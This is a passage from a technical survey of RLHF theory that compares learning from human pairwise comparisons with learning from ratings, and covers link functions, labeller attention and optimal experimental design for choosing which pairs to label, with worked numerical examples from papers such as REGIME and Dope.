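Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, come to a much more favourable view of comparisons. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They show how to run an ordinary reward-based learner on comparisons by placing an interface between the learner and the people:

1. *Reference.* The interface runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory, τ₀, for later comparisons.
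2. *Check.* When the learner needs a reward for a trajectory τ, the interface looks at all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. If they nearly agree on how much better τ is than τ₀, it supplies that number without asking anyone.
3. *Ask.* Otherwise people compare τ with τ₀ several times. The interface converts the share of wins into a reward difference. If τ wins 73% of the time, for example, the difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.
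4. *Update.* The interface discards reward functions that fit the new answers badly.

The learner needs no more episodes than it would with numerical rewards. The number of human comparisons is at most about

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2},$$

where d measures the richness of the candidate reward functions and g is the reward error that the learner can tolerate. The remaining quantity, α, is the smallest slope of the *link function*, which turns a reward difference into a probability of being chosen. In the Bradley–Terry model the link function is the logistic function.

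The number of comparisons doesn't grow with the number of episodes, so a learner that needs millions of episodes requires far less feedback. But α can be tiny, which makes the factor 1/α² very large.

| Items that people compare | Largest possible gap | 1/α² |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 1 | 26 |
| Arguments of 20 sentences | 20 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Essays of 200 sentences | 200 | about 5 × 10¹⁷³ |

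This is the same flattening of the logistic curve that makes a thumbs-up on a long, good essay uninformative. A fixed random reference makes the problem worse, because once the learner writes well, its essays win almost every time and the share of wins no longer distinguishes a good essay from an excellent one. The claim that learning from comparisons is only slightly harder than learning from ratings is therefore convincing for short pieces, but not for long ones whose quality varies widely.

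### Comparing options that are nearly equal

A learner can avoid the flat part of the curve by comparing options of similar quality. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea where each option is a single choice, such as the wording of a prompt. Bayesian optimization looks for the best option in a small number of slow or expensive trials, assuming that similar options have similar values.

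The algorithm works in rounds. In each round it repeatedly requests a comparison of the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, and at the end it eliminates the options that are unlikely to be the best. The remaining options become more similar in quality, so later comparisons fall where the logistic curve is steepest. If values lie between −5 and 5, the inverse of the slope can exceed 22,000, and an earlier regret bound contained the square of that number. For nearly equal options, the inverse is only about 4.

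The resulting regret after T comparisons is of order √(Γ(T)·T), where Γ(T) measures how complicated the unknown value function can be. The best bounds for numerical scores have the same form. Kayal and colleagues conclude that a learner needs about as many comparisons as scores to find a nearly optimal option, though this refers to growth rates and ignores constant factors.

### Dueling regret

When a learner shows people two outputs at a time, they have to read both. Kayal and colleagues therefore count the losses from both options. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, do the same for policies. If the learner runs policies π₁,ₜ and π₂,ₜ in round t, its *dueling regret* is

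$$\text{Regret}_D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ V(\pi^{*}) - \frac{V(\pi_{1,t}) + V(\pi_{2,t})}{2} \right].$$

Suppose the best policy writes essays worth 150 points on average. A duel between essays worth 150 and 148 adds 1 point of dueling regret, while a duel between essays worth 150 and 20 adds 65.

Kausik and colleagues prove that an ordinary algorithm always fails if it treats each pair of policies as one large policy and counts a win for the first member as its reward. The surest way to make the first essay win is to pair it with a terrible one, so the learner ends up adding something like 65 points to its dueling regret in every round, and the total grows in proportion to T. Their own method keeps only the policies that could still be the best and runs the duel between them with the most uncertain outcome, so both essays in each pair improve over time.

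Their model also allows the reader to have a hidden state, such as growing confidence or irritation, that depends on everything read so far and affects the judgement. Even so, their bound on dueling regret has the same form as their bound for feedback on one trajectory at a time, and both grow as √T. They call the latter feedback "cardinal", but in their main results each label is a yes or no, so it is binary feedback in the sense of the earlier sections. Their result therefore shows that learning from comparisons can be only a little harder than learning from approvals, which is a weaker claim than saying that comparisons are equivalent to numerical ratings.

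### Why the results do not conflict

The main differences lie in the assumptions.

| Result | Permitted comparisons | Assumed link function | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Lipton | Pieces with the same goal | Bradley–Terry | The relative worth of goals stays unknown |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Answers to the same prompt | None; the better answer always wins | The sizes of the gaps stay unknown |
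| Wang and colleagues | Any two trajectories that the learner has produced | Known, with slope at least α | Learners can recover reward differences |
| Kayal and colleagues | Any two options | Known logistic function | Comparisons match scores in growth rate |
| Kausik and colleagues | Trajectories from any two policies | Slope neither too small nor too large | Comparisons match approvals in growth rate |

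Yan and Lipton's counterexample no longer works if people may compare across goals, as the last three results allow. Whitfill and Slocum's argument does not apply if the learner knows the link function and can estimate percentages. Wang and colleagues agree that the link function is essential. They prove that if it is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even when only two link functions are possible. The same can happen if the better item always wins.

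In the last case, a perfectly consistent labeller can be less informative than an erratic one. Suppose one policy always writes a fair essay, and another writes a brilliant or a terrible one with equal probability. If brilliant, fair and terrible essays are worth 10, 4 and 0, the risky policy is better on average, at 5 against 4. If they are worth 10, 6 and 0, the safe policy is better. A perfectly consistent labeller gives the same labels either way, always preferring brilliant to fair and fair to terrible. An erratic labeller would choose the fair essay over the terrible one more often when it is worth 6, and the percentage would reveal the gap in value. People could also show which policy is better by choosing between a certain fair essay and a coin toss for the other two. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as a possible way to obtain ratings.

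When voters disagree, knowing the link function may not be enough to tell which answer is better. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), comparison probabilities cannot reliably identify the answer with the highest total benefit unless the link is linear, even with one prompt and two answers. Suppose 30% of people prefer answer A by 10 points and 70% prefer answer B by 1 point. With logistic choices, A gets 48.8% of the votes, although it is better by 2.3 points on average. If everyone preferred B by about 0.05 points, A would still get 48.8%, but B would be better. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by assuming that only the developer's preferences count.

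### When the labeller misses the difference

Xing argues that the link can also vary from one pair to the next, because some differences are harder to notice than others. In this model the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\eta + \beta\Delta),$$

where Δ is the gap that a careful reader would find, β measures how much attention the labeller gives to it, and η is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a habit of choosing the first answer.

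Without bias, a gap of 0.2 with full attention (β = 1) and a gap of 2 with β = 0.1 both give a 55% vote. The Bradley–Terry model would treat both as small gaps, though in the second case the labeller may have overlooked a serious error. More labels of the same type make the 55% estimate more precise but do not show which explanation is right.

Even if the learner knows β, low attention increases the number of labels needed, which grows as 1/(β²δ²) for a gap of δ. For a gap of 2 and an error rate of at most 5%, Xing's lower bound is 82 labels at β = 0.1 and 325 at β = 0.05.

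Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when each vote is right. Xing's example has three items, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Labellers easily see B's advantage over C but pay less attention to A's advantages. In one of Xing's settings, 100 comparisons of each pair produce roughly the following votes.

| Pair | True gap | Votes for the better item |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60 |
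| A and C | 2 | 60 |
| B and C | 1 | 88 |

The majority is correct for every pair. But when each pair appears equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the items by their total wins. A has 120 wins, B has 128 and C has 52. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so a system trained on them would favor B over A. B scores higher because it beats C by a large margin, even though that margin doesn't reflect a large difference in quality.

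Adding up the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of votes) around a loop reveals such data. If every item had a single score, the sum around any loop would be zero, because (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

Xing looked for this trace in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, so no set of scores could produce it. In simulations where each model had one score, chance produced 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% one time in twenty. The probability of a result as extreme as the real one was 0.008.

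This is good evidence that no single set of scores fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is small. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, which raised the probability to 0.06. It also doesn't show that attention causes the misfit. The votes combine many people and prompts, so a model that is good at programming but poor at poetry could produce loops even if every voter read carefully.

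Response times may help separate small gaps from large ones. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to decide which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. The response time gave some information about the size of the gap, which a single choice gave almost none of. But these participants knew exactly what to look for. A labeller who never notices a false statement may answer just as quickly as one who reads two sound answers, so the result does not yet show that timing can expose overlooked errors.

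### The case against ratings

Whitfill and Slocum say researchers have mostly avoided numerical ratings because they worried about noise, inconsistent scales and mental effort. Noise can make a comparison more useful than a more detailed rating. For two nearly equal arguments, one Bradley–Terry comparison provides information of 1/4 about the gap between them. Two independent ratings, each with a standard deviation of s, provide 1/(2s²), so the two methods are equally informative when s is about 1.4 points. If s is 4.5 points, one comparison is as informative as about ten pairs of ratings. But if the gap is 8 points and s is still 4.5, one pair of ratings provides as much information as about 75 comparisons, because people nearly always choose the same argument. Ratings are thus most useful for finding large differences, and comparisons for refining a choice between good options.

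Ratings are less reliable when people use the scale differently. Suppose that in World 1 one labeller rates all the statistical arguments and is 8 points stricter than the labeller who rates the anecdotes. The careful versions of both then get a 4, and the learner sees no difference between the goals. This kind of strictness doesn't affect comparisons, because a constant added to both items cancels. But a goal's value also cancels when people compare only pieces written for that goal. A team that uses ratings can reduce the effect of strictness by having every labeller rate pieces for several goals.

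Whitfill and Slocum's payments also reduce it, since labellers value the difference between two answers and use a familiar unit. Whitfill and Slocum put labellers on a common scale by dividing each person's figures by that person's standard deviation, which corrects for someone who names large sums for everything. But if one labeller received most of the serious medical errors, the correction would make those errors look less important than they were. The payments were also hypothetical.

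Naming a sum seems to take little extra effort for chatbot answers. The labellers reported that it took about 6–10% longer than choosing, though this is anecdotal. For longer outputs, reading may take more time than judging. Comparing two arguments requires reading 40 sentences instead of the 20 needed to rate one, so rating could be quicker. Neither method guarantees careful reading, and a labeller who overlooks a false statement will offer nothing to have it corrected.

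## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The usefulness of a comparison depends on the pair as well as the labeller. If two arguments cite the same evidence and differ only in clarity, a label helps the learner estimate how much the reader values clarity, but not how much they value evidence. A team that can generate thousands of pairs of arguments but can pay for only a few hundred labels has to decide which pairs to show people. Statisticians call the study of such decisions *optimal experimental design*.

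### What one label measures

Let x = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference between the total features of two arguments. Under the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward, labellers choose A with probability σ(⟨x, θ*⟩), so the label measures the unknown weights θ* only in the direction x. The information matrix adds up the contributions of all n labels:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma'(\langle x_i, \theta^{*} \rangle)\, x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

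Here σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. It is ¼ when two arguments are equally good and falls towards zero as the gap between them grows. With enough labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about √(xᵀV⁻¹x) for two arguments whose features differ by x.

Suppose the learner already knows the reader's weight for relevance and needs to find the weights for evidence and clarity, which are 0.3 and 0.2. The available pairs differ by at most one sentence that cites evidence and one clear sentence. The gap is then at most 0.5, so the slope stays close to ¼. The table compares three ways to allocate 100 labels.

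| What the pairs differ in | Standard error, evidence | Standard error, clarity | Determinant of V | Smallest eigenvalue of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in 99, clarity in 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 6.2 | 0.25 |
| Evidence in 50, clarity in 50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 156 | 12.5 |
| Both features in all 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 625 | 25 |

A team might end up with the first allocation by picking pairs at random from a collection in which clarity rarely varies. With only one clarity label, the standard error of the clarity weight is ten times as large as the weight. An even split greatly reduces this error and makes the evidence weight only slightly less certain.

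The third allocation does better still. In half of its pairs, one argument has both the extra evidence and the extra clear sentence. In the other half, one argument has the evidence and the other has the clear sentence. Every label then measures both weights, and the cross terms cancel:

$$\frac{50}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{50}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}25&0\\0&25\end{pmatrix}.$$

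It would take 200 labels to reach the same precision by testing one feature at a time.

Even so, the standard error for clarity is as large as the weight. If the arguments in the third allocation differed by five sentences in each feature instead of one, both standard errors would fall to about 0.06. Information grows with the square of the feature difference until the difference is so large that labellers nearly always make the same choice.

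### Criteria for a good design

A *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of the information matrix. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipse around the estimate (an ellipsoid if there are more than two features), and a larger determinant means a smaller ellipse. In the example, the third allocation's ellipse has a tenth of the area of the first's.

An *E-optimal* design maximises the smallest eigenvalue, which shortens the longest axis of the ellipse. Du and colleagues' E-LinUCB uses this criterion for its initial exploration.

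The third allocation is best by both criteria, but the two can lead to different designs when some features are easier to measure. Suppose each pair can differ in only one feature, by three sentences for evidence or by one for clarity. The D-optimal design still splits the labels evenly, with standard errors of about 0.09 for evidence and 0.28 for clarity. The E-optimal design assigns 90 of the 100 labels to clarity, which makes both standard errors about 0.21.

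A third criterion, *G-optimality*, minimises the largest standard error over all the candidate pairs. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that it leads to the same designs as D-optimality. Let π(x) be the share of labels that a design gives to pairs with difference x, and let V_π = Σ π(x)xxᵀ, which leaves out the slopes. If the candidate differences span all d dimensions, the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem states that the following are equivalent:

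- π maximises the determinant of V_π.
- π minimises the largest value of xᵀV_π⁻¹x over the candidate pairs.
- That largest value equals d.

The average of xᵀV_π⁻¹x, weighted by π, is always d, so the largest value is at least d. If some pair has a value above d, moving a little of the budget to that pair increases the determinant, so no pair has a value above d when the determinant is at its maximum.

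In the third allocation, V_π is the identity matrix. A pair that differs in both features then has the value 1 + 1 = 2 = d, so the design is optimal. With the even split, the same pair has the value 4.

The resulting guarantee depends on the number of features but not on the number of candidate pairs. With 100 features, 10,000 labels and slopes near ¼, the standard error of every candidate gap is at most √(4 × 100/10,000) = 0.2. With d features, there is always an optimal design that uses at most d(d + 1)/2 different pairs.

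### REGIME: explore first, ask later

A learner that acts in an environment can't simply order a pair of trajectories with the features it wants. It chooses policies, and the environment helps determine what they produce. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend experimental design to this setting with an algorithm called REGIME:

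1. *Learn a simulator.* The learner explores the environment without any reward and estimates how actions change the state. It can then predict the average features φ̂(π) of the trajectories that any policy π would produce.
2. *Choose pairs of policies.* It looks for the two policies whose feature difference it knows least about:

$$(\pi^0,\pi^1) = \arg\max_{\pi^0,\pi^1} \; \left\| \hat\phi(\pi^0)-\hat\phi(\pi^1) \right\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad \|x\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x}.$$

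The matrix Σ starts as a multiple of the identity. The learner chooses N pairs of policies, and after each choice it adds xxᵀ to Σ, where x is the predicted difference between the two policies. It then runs both policies in each pair once, and labellers compare the two resulting trajectories. The learner fits the reward by finding the weights that make the labellers' answers most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, it picks the policy with the highest estimated reward in the simulator.

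In the two-feature example, REGIME would first choose a pair in which one output scores higher on both evidence and clarity. The most uncertain pair would then be the one in which one output scores higher on evidence and the other on clarity. REGIME would keep alternating between these two pairs, reproducing the best allocation in the table.

Exploration needs no labels because a comparison adds the same xxᵀ to Σ whatever the answer, so the learner can calculate a pair's contribution before anyone judges it. The true information also depends on the slope, and therefore on the unknown reward, but the analysis assumes the smallest possible slope. Learning the transitions needs no labels either, because the learner can observe how the state changes.

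This order of work lets labellers judge all the pairs in parallel instead of waiting for the learner to update between questions. A team could also show the same trajectories to a different reader and learn that reader's weights, provided the same features determine both readers' tastes.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy is within ε of the best one available. Leaving out logarithms, the horizon and the bounds on the features and weights, the number of labels needed is about

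$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where α is again the smallest slope of the link function. In a problem with S states and A actions, the learner also needs about S²Ad/ε² trajectories to learn the transitions, but nobody has to label those. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues needs about as many trajectories in total and a label for every pair.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 features, and total rewards differ by at most 1. REGIME needs about 2,600/ε² labels and 100 million/ε² trajectories. The earlier algorithm would need nearly 40,000 times as many labels.

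These figures are useful for comparing methods but not for planning a budget. For fixed bounds on features and weights, the full label count grows with the fifth power of the horizon, which contributes a factor of about 3 × 10¹¹ for a 200-step essay. The factor 1/α² also grows exponentially with the largest possible gap, as in Wang and colleagues' method.

To reduce the second problem, Zhan and colleagues propose showing people two actions in the same state and asking which would turn out better if the learner acted optimally afterwards. A good writer can usually recover from one weak sentence, so the gaps between actions should be much smaller than the gaps between whole essays. If they never exceed 2 points, 1/α² is only about 91. However, the labeller has to imagine the best possible continuation of each essay, which may be harder than reading two finished ones.

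### Batches and random exploration

Another weakness of REGIME is that finding the least-known pair of policies is intractable even with finitely many states and actions, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the search with random exploration. In each round, their learner draws random reward weights, much as SegBiTS does, then uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a good policy for them. People compare one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy.

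The version designed to find a good final policy needs about d³/(αε²) comparisons. This bound has one more factor of d than REGIME's and one fewer factor of 1/α, so it is lower when 1/α is larger than d, the number of features.

A refined version sends comparisons to labellers in batches. The learner collects unlabelled trajectory pairs until the determinant of its information matrix, computed as if every pair had been labelled, has grown by a set proportion. It then selects pairs from the batch one at a time, always taking the one that would increase the determinant most, until the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given. If a few varied pairs carry most of the information, labellers never see the rest. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

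The refined version has the same regret guarantee up to a constant, but it is not guaranteed to need fewer labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that, by an existing lower bound, any learner with regret proportional to √T over T rounds needs a number of labels proportional to T in the worst case.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright, with preferences generated by a program from the task's true reward. Over 10 runs, the learners trained on these preferences did about as well as one trained directly on the reward. The version with optimal design scored highest and used far fewer comparisons than the others. The results show that the algorithm works on a simple task when the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

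### Designing for an accurate ranking

For many language-model datasets, the pairs already exist and the learner only chooses among them. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of questions, each with several candidate answers. A labeller ranks all the answers to one question at a time, and the learner tries to rank the answers to every question correctly.

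The Dope algorithm is based on an extension of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem from single feature differences to lists, because one ranking measures several differences at once. Dope computes a D-optimal distribution over the questions, draws questions from it and fits the weights to the rankings. This distribution does not depend on the answers, so a team can compute it before labelling starts.

"Learning from Sparse Human Feedback on Large Outputs" also gives an example in which choosing questions at random works badly because one feature matters for only one question. With 2,000 questions and 500 labels, random sampling has about a 22% chance of including that question at all, while a D-optimal design gives it a fixed share of the labels.

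In their experiments, Dope matched the best ranking accuracy of the closest competing method with far fewer labels.

| Test | Questions | Answers per question | Features | Labels for the closest method | Labels for Dope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

Nectar and Anthropic are collections of real questions with answers from language models, but the labels in all three tests were simulated. For the two real collections, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to the existing preferences and used it to generate new rankings. The linear model was therefore correct by construction, and the savings may be smaller with human labellers.

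### Spending labels on undecided pairs

D-optimal and G-optimal designs treat uncertainty about every gap alike, even when the data already show which answer is better. Suppose one gap is estimated at 2 ± 1.5 and another at 0.2 ± 0.5. A G-optimal method would collect more comparisons of the first pair because its interval is wider. But that interval is entirely above zero, so the better answer is already clear. The second interval includes zero, so either answer in that pair could still be better.

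Zhao and Jun (2026) use this distinction to choose questions in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the largest *remaining uncertainty*, defined as the half-width of the interval minus the absolute value of the estimated gap. This is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the algorithm asks about the second.

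The new algorithm can need far fewer labels than a method that uses only interval widths. Suppose there are d pairs, each measuring a different weight, and every gap is 1 except the last, which is ε. The width-only method measures every gap as precisely as the smallest, so it needs about d/ε² labels to identify every winner. The new algorithm needs about d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is about 200 labels instead of 10,000.

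Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm, whose label count depends on how difficult the particular set of pairs is. The main term of this count is within a constant factor of a lower bound for any method, provided the gaps are not too large. A practical drawback is that the algorithm must collect a second set of labels for all the pairs it chose, because the statistical guarantee for the final model does not hold for labels whose selection depended on earlier answers.

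A method that tries to identify the better answer in every pair can use most of its labels on pairs whose answers hardly differ. If the last gap in the example were 0.01, identifying the better answer would take about 10,000 labels, although choosing the worse one would lose only a hundredth of a point. Zhao and Jun report better results than existing methods on real preference data and synthetic data, but they leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the language model trained on it.

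### Designing for the trained model

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) study that link in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* A language model can write extra answers cheaply, but human labels are expensive, so a team could generate many answers to each prompt and label only the most useful pairs. The team then trains the model on those labels with DPO, under the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model.

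They prove that, with n labels, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\right).$$

The matrix Σ_D describes which directions the chosen pairs measure, the matrix I describes how much an error in each direction harms the trained model, and the trace adds up this harm across directions. The upper and lower bounds both have this form, so no training method using the same pairs can do better by more than a constant factor.

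Suppose again that each pair differs in either evidence or clarity, and that an error in the evidence weight does nine times as much harm as an equal error in the clarity weight. If a share p of the labels goes to evidence, the trace is 9/p + 1/(1 − p). An even split, which is D-optimal, gives 20. The minimum is 16, at p = ¾. With that split, 80 labels would do as well as 100 split evenly.

Both matrices depend on the weights the team is trying to learn, so Han and colleagues calculate them from the original model instead. This is reasonable because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. The guarantee weakens as the distance between the two models grows.

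In synthetic tests, this practical design did almost as well as one that used the true weights. It beat choosing pairs at random, especially with small budgets. Picking answers in proportion to how often the original model writes them did worst, and many teams collect data in roughly this way.

They then trained real language models:

- *Film reviews.* GPT-2-large learned to write positive reviews from 175 comparisons. The design chose either 175 prompts from 1,000 or one pair from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. Both choices gave a higher reward for the same distance from the original model.
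- *Assistant conversations.* Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, learned from 80,400 or 96,480 pairs out of 160,800 in a collection of human preferences. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the designed datasets led to more wins than arbitrary ones of the same size.

The second experiment is better evidence than a simulation because its features and preference model were only approximations. But the baseline datasets in both language-model experiments consisted of arbitrary pairs, so the results support careful selection in general and do not show that this criterion beats a D-optimal design.

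### Choosing the labeller too

A team can also choose who answers each question. According to Zhao and Jun, a 2024 method by Pangpang Liu, Chengchun Shi and Will Wei Sun combines D-optimal design with a model of each labeller's expertise.

In Xing's model, halving a labeller's attention quadruples the number of labels needed. If expertise works the same way, an expert who responds to the full gap between two arguments is the better choice at up to four times the price of a novice who responds to half of it. A labeller may also be an expert on evidence but a novice on style, and then the best pair to ask about depends on which labellers are available. Both choices require estimating each labeller's expertise, which uses up some of the labels.

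### How optimism can waste comparisons

Hier-UCB-VI and many other learners explore optimistically. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that this can fail badly when the feedback is a comparison. It analyses VPO, an algorithm that repeatedly draws two answers from its current policy, receives a judgment of which is better, and updates the policy using an optimistic reward estimate.

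Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so VPO measures each answer against a fixed baseline mixture of answers. In the counterexample, there are three answers. Answer a₀ is worth 1, a₁ and a₂ are worth 0, and the baseline consists mostly of a₀. The failure happens as follows:

1. VPO starts by choosing answers uniformly. With probability 4/9, neither of the first two answers it draws is a₀.
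2. It now has no information on how a₁ and a₂ compare with a₀. Its optimistic estimate gives the better-looking of them the maximum reward, r_max, and gives a₀ zero.
3. The new policy chooses a₀ with probability of at most about exp(−r_max/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. The next comparison is therefore almost certainly between a₁ and a₂ again. The label gives no information about a₀, so the optimistic estimate remains just as wrong.

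With probability at least 16%, VPO loses at least half a point in every round after the first for about exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, so its regret grows linearly over that period. If r_max = 1 and β = 0.05, the period lasts about 240 million rounds.

Li and Yan show that a natural fix, always comparing the current policy's answer with one from the original model, can also fail. Two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, essentially use this method. Suppose the original model writes a terrible answer 99.98% of the time, and the two alternatives are worth 10 and 8. Nearly every comparison is then between a good answer and the terrible one, and the good answer wins. With probability at least 1/64, the learner still hasn't found out which of the two good answers is better after 10,000 rounds, and it loses at least 0.01 in each round after the first. Wang and colleagues' fixed reference trajectory causes a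 similar loss of information.

The proposed remedy is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and to use the latest policy as the baseline for the optimistic estimate. The previous policy improves along with the current one, so the comparisons remain informative. The regret then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small, and no other factor in the bound is exponential in r_max/β. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also compare each new policy with the previous one, but explore randomly instead of optimistically.

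The guarantee covers only a finite list of answers to a single prompt, and its bound grows polynomially with the list's length, so it doesn't extend to language models, which can write an astronomical number of answers. A learner that can choose its pairs freely can also avoid the counterexamples easily. With three answers, a D-optimal design would divide the labels equally among the three pairs, and the learner would quickly find the best answer. The lower bounds therefore show that certain ways of picking pairs are flawed, not that comparisons are inherently slow to learn from.

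### When the assumptions fail

All these guarantees assume that the features capture what the reader cares about. In the earlier example, the reader dislikes repetition but no feature measures it. Suppose each repetitive sentence lowers the reward by 0.2 points. If every extra sentence of evidence in the chosen pairs comes with a repetitive one, the learner will estimate that a sentence of evidence is worth about 0.1 points instead of 0.3. More labels of this kind will reduce the uncertainty around that estimate without correcting it. An optimal design can make the error harder to discover because it may use very few kinds of pairs. A team could guard against this by setting aside some labels for randomly chosen pairs and checking how well the fitted reward predicts them.

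The designs also rely on the Bradley–Terry model to calculate how useful a label is. Methods that favour nearly equal pairs are especially vulnerable to bias. If one answer is better by 0.1 but labellers have a bias of 0.3 towards the other, perhaps because it is longer, they choose the better answer only 45% of the time. Asking more people would then make the worse answer more likely to win. Showing the answers in random order cancels a habit of picking the first one, but not a preference for length.

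REGIME also depends on an accurate simulator. For the 200-step essay with ten features, its theorem guarantees a final policy within 10 points of the best only if the predicted probabilities of the next state are off by no more than about two ten-millionths in total. (This assumes bounds of 1 on features and weights, and a log N of 20.) A writer meets this requirement because its transitions are known exactly. For an agent that uses websites or deals with other people, no realistic amount of exploration would produce such an accurate simulator. REGIME might still work well with a rougher one, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that it does.

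## Dividing comparisons between the plan and its parts

REGIME chooses comparisons for a learner with a single policy. Yan and Lipton's Hier-REGIME adapts it to a learner with two levels by running it first on the parts of an output and then on the plans. Plans can need their own comparisons because, by Proposition 1, comparing only parts written for the same goal may leave the relative worth of the goals unknown. A team therefore has to divide its labels between parts and plans, and decide what to ask someone judging a plan that nobody has written out.

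### Comparing the parts

In the part stage, Hier-REGIME applies REGIME to the low-level policies of all the sub-problems together. It makes the same assumptions and uses the same kind of simulator. For each comparison, it picks the two policies whose difference is most uncertain, and a person compares one piece from each. After N_l comparisons, the algorithm fits the weights to all the answers. For each sub-problem, it keeps the low-level policy with the highest predicted reward under those weights.

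All the sub-problems share one set of weights, so a label about the clarity of a statistical argument also helps the learner write clear anecdotes. Suppose a team buys 500 comparisons, ten for each of 50 kinds of argument. A learner that fitted each kind separately would estimate each set of weights from ten comparisons. Hier-REGIME estimates the shared weights from all 500, which makes the standard errors about seven times smaller (the square root of 50).

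The low-level policies must also reach their goals. To ensure this, Hier-UCB-VI adds a bonus, κ, to people's ratings. In Hier-REGIME, the bonus is part of the labeller's judgement. The feature list has an extra entry that equals 1 if a piece ends in its goal state, and κ is the weight on that entry. Yan and Lipton assume that instructions to labellers can raise κ above any threshold they choose. They use the same threshold as for ratings, so a labeller of essays would have to treat a missed goal as a loss of at least 400 points.

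### Comparing the plans

In the plan stage, Hier-REGIME holds the learned low-level policies fixed and collects N_h comparisons of high-level policies in the same way. It predicts a plan's features by adding up the features of the parts that the fixed low-level policies would write. People compare outlines of 10 choices, which is within the 20-step limit. The learner then refits the weights and picks the high-level policy with the highest predicted reward.

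The algorithm as printed uses only the plan comparisons for this last fit, but the likelihood formula in the appendix also includes the comparisons of parts. Including them seems better, since they provide information about the same weights.

Holding the low-level policies fixed avoids a large search. A learner that varied both levels would have to consider each plan with every combination of low-level policies. With two candidate policies for each of 50 kinds of argument, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵.

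The learner can skip this search because small losses in the writing add up to only a small loss overall. If each learned low-level policy scores within 0.1 points of the best possible for its argument, bonus included, then using these policies to carry out the best plan loses at most 1 point over its ten arguments. The learner can therefore do nearly as well as the best plan with perfect writing by finding the best plan for the policies it already has. The losses add up this way only because the bonus penalises missed goals.

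### What to ask about a plan

In this model, an outline is worth the total reward of the arguments that the low-level policies would write from it, so the labeller has to imagine those arguments. Yan and Lipton consider two kinds of comparison. The labeller compares plans as the present low-level policies would carry them out in *current-feedback*, and as perfect low-level policies would in *idealized-feedback*.

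Suppose plans A and B differ in only one place, where A has a statistical argument and B has an anecdote. The learner starts out bad at statistics and improves.

| Quality of the writing | Statistical argument | Anecdote | Chance that a labeller prefers plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| After few labels | 10 | 13 | 5% |
| After many labels | 15 | 13.8 | 77% |
| Perfect | 16 | 14 | 88% |

Under idealized-feedback, labellers choose plan A 88% of the time regardless of how well the learner writes, but under current-feedback, their answers depend on how well the low-level policies perform at that point in training.

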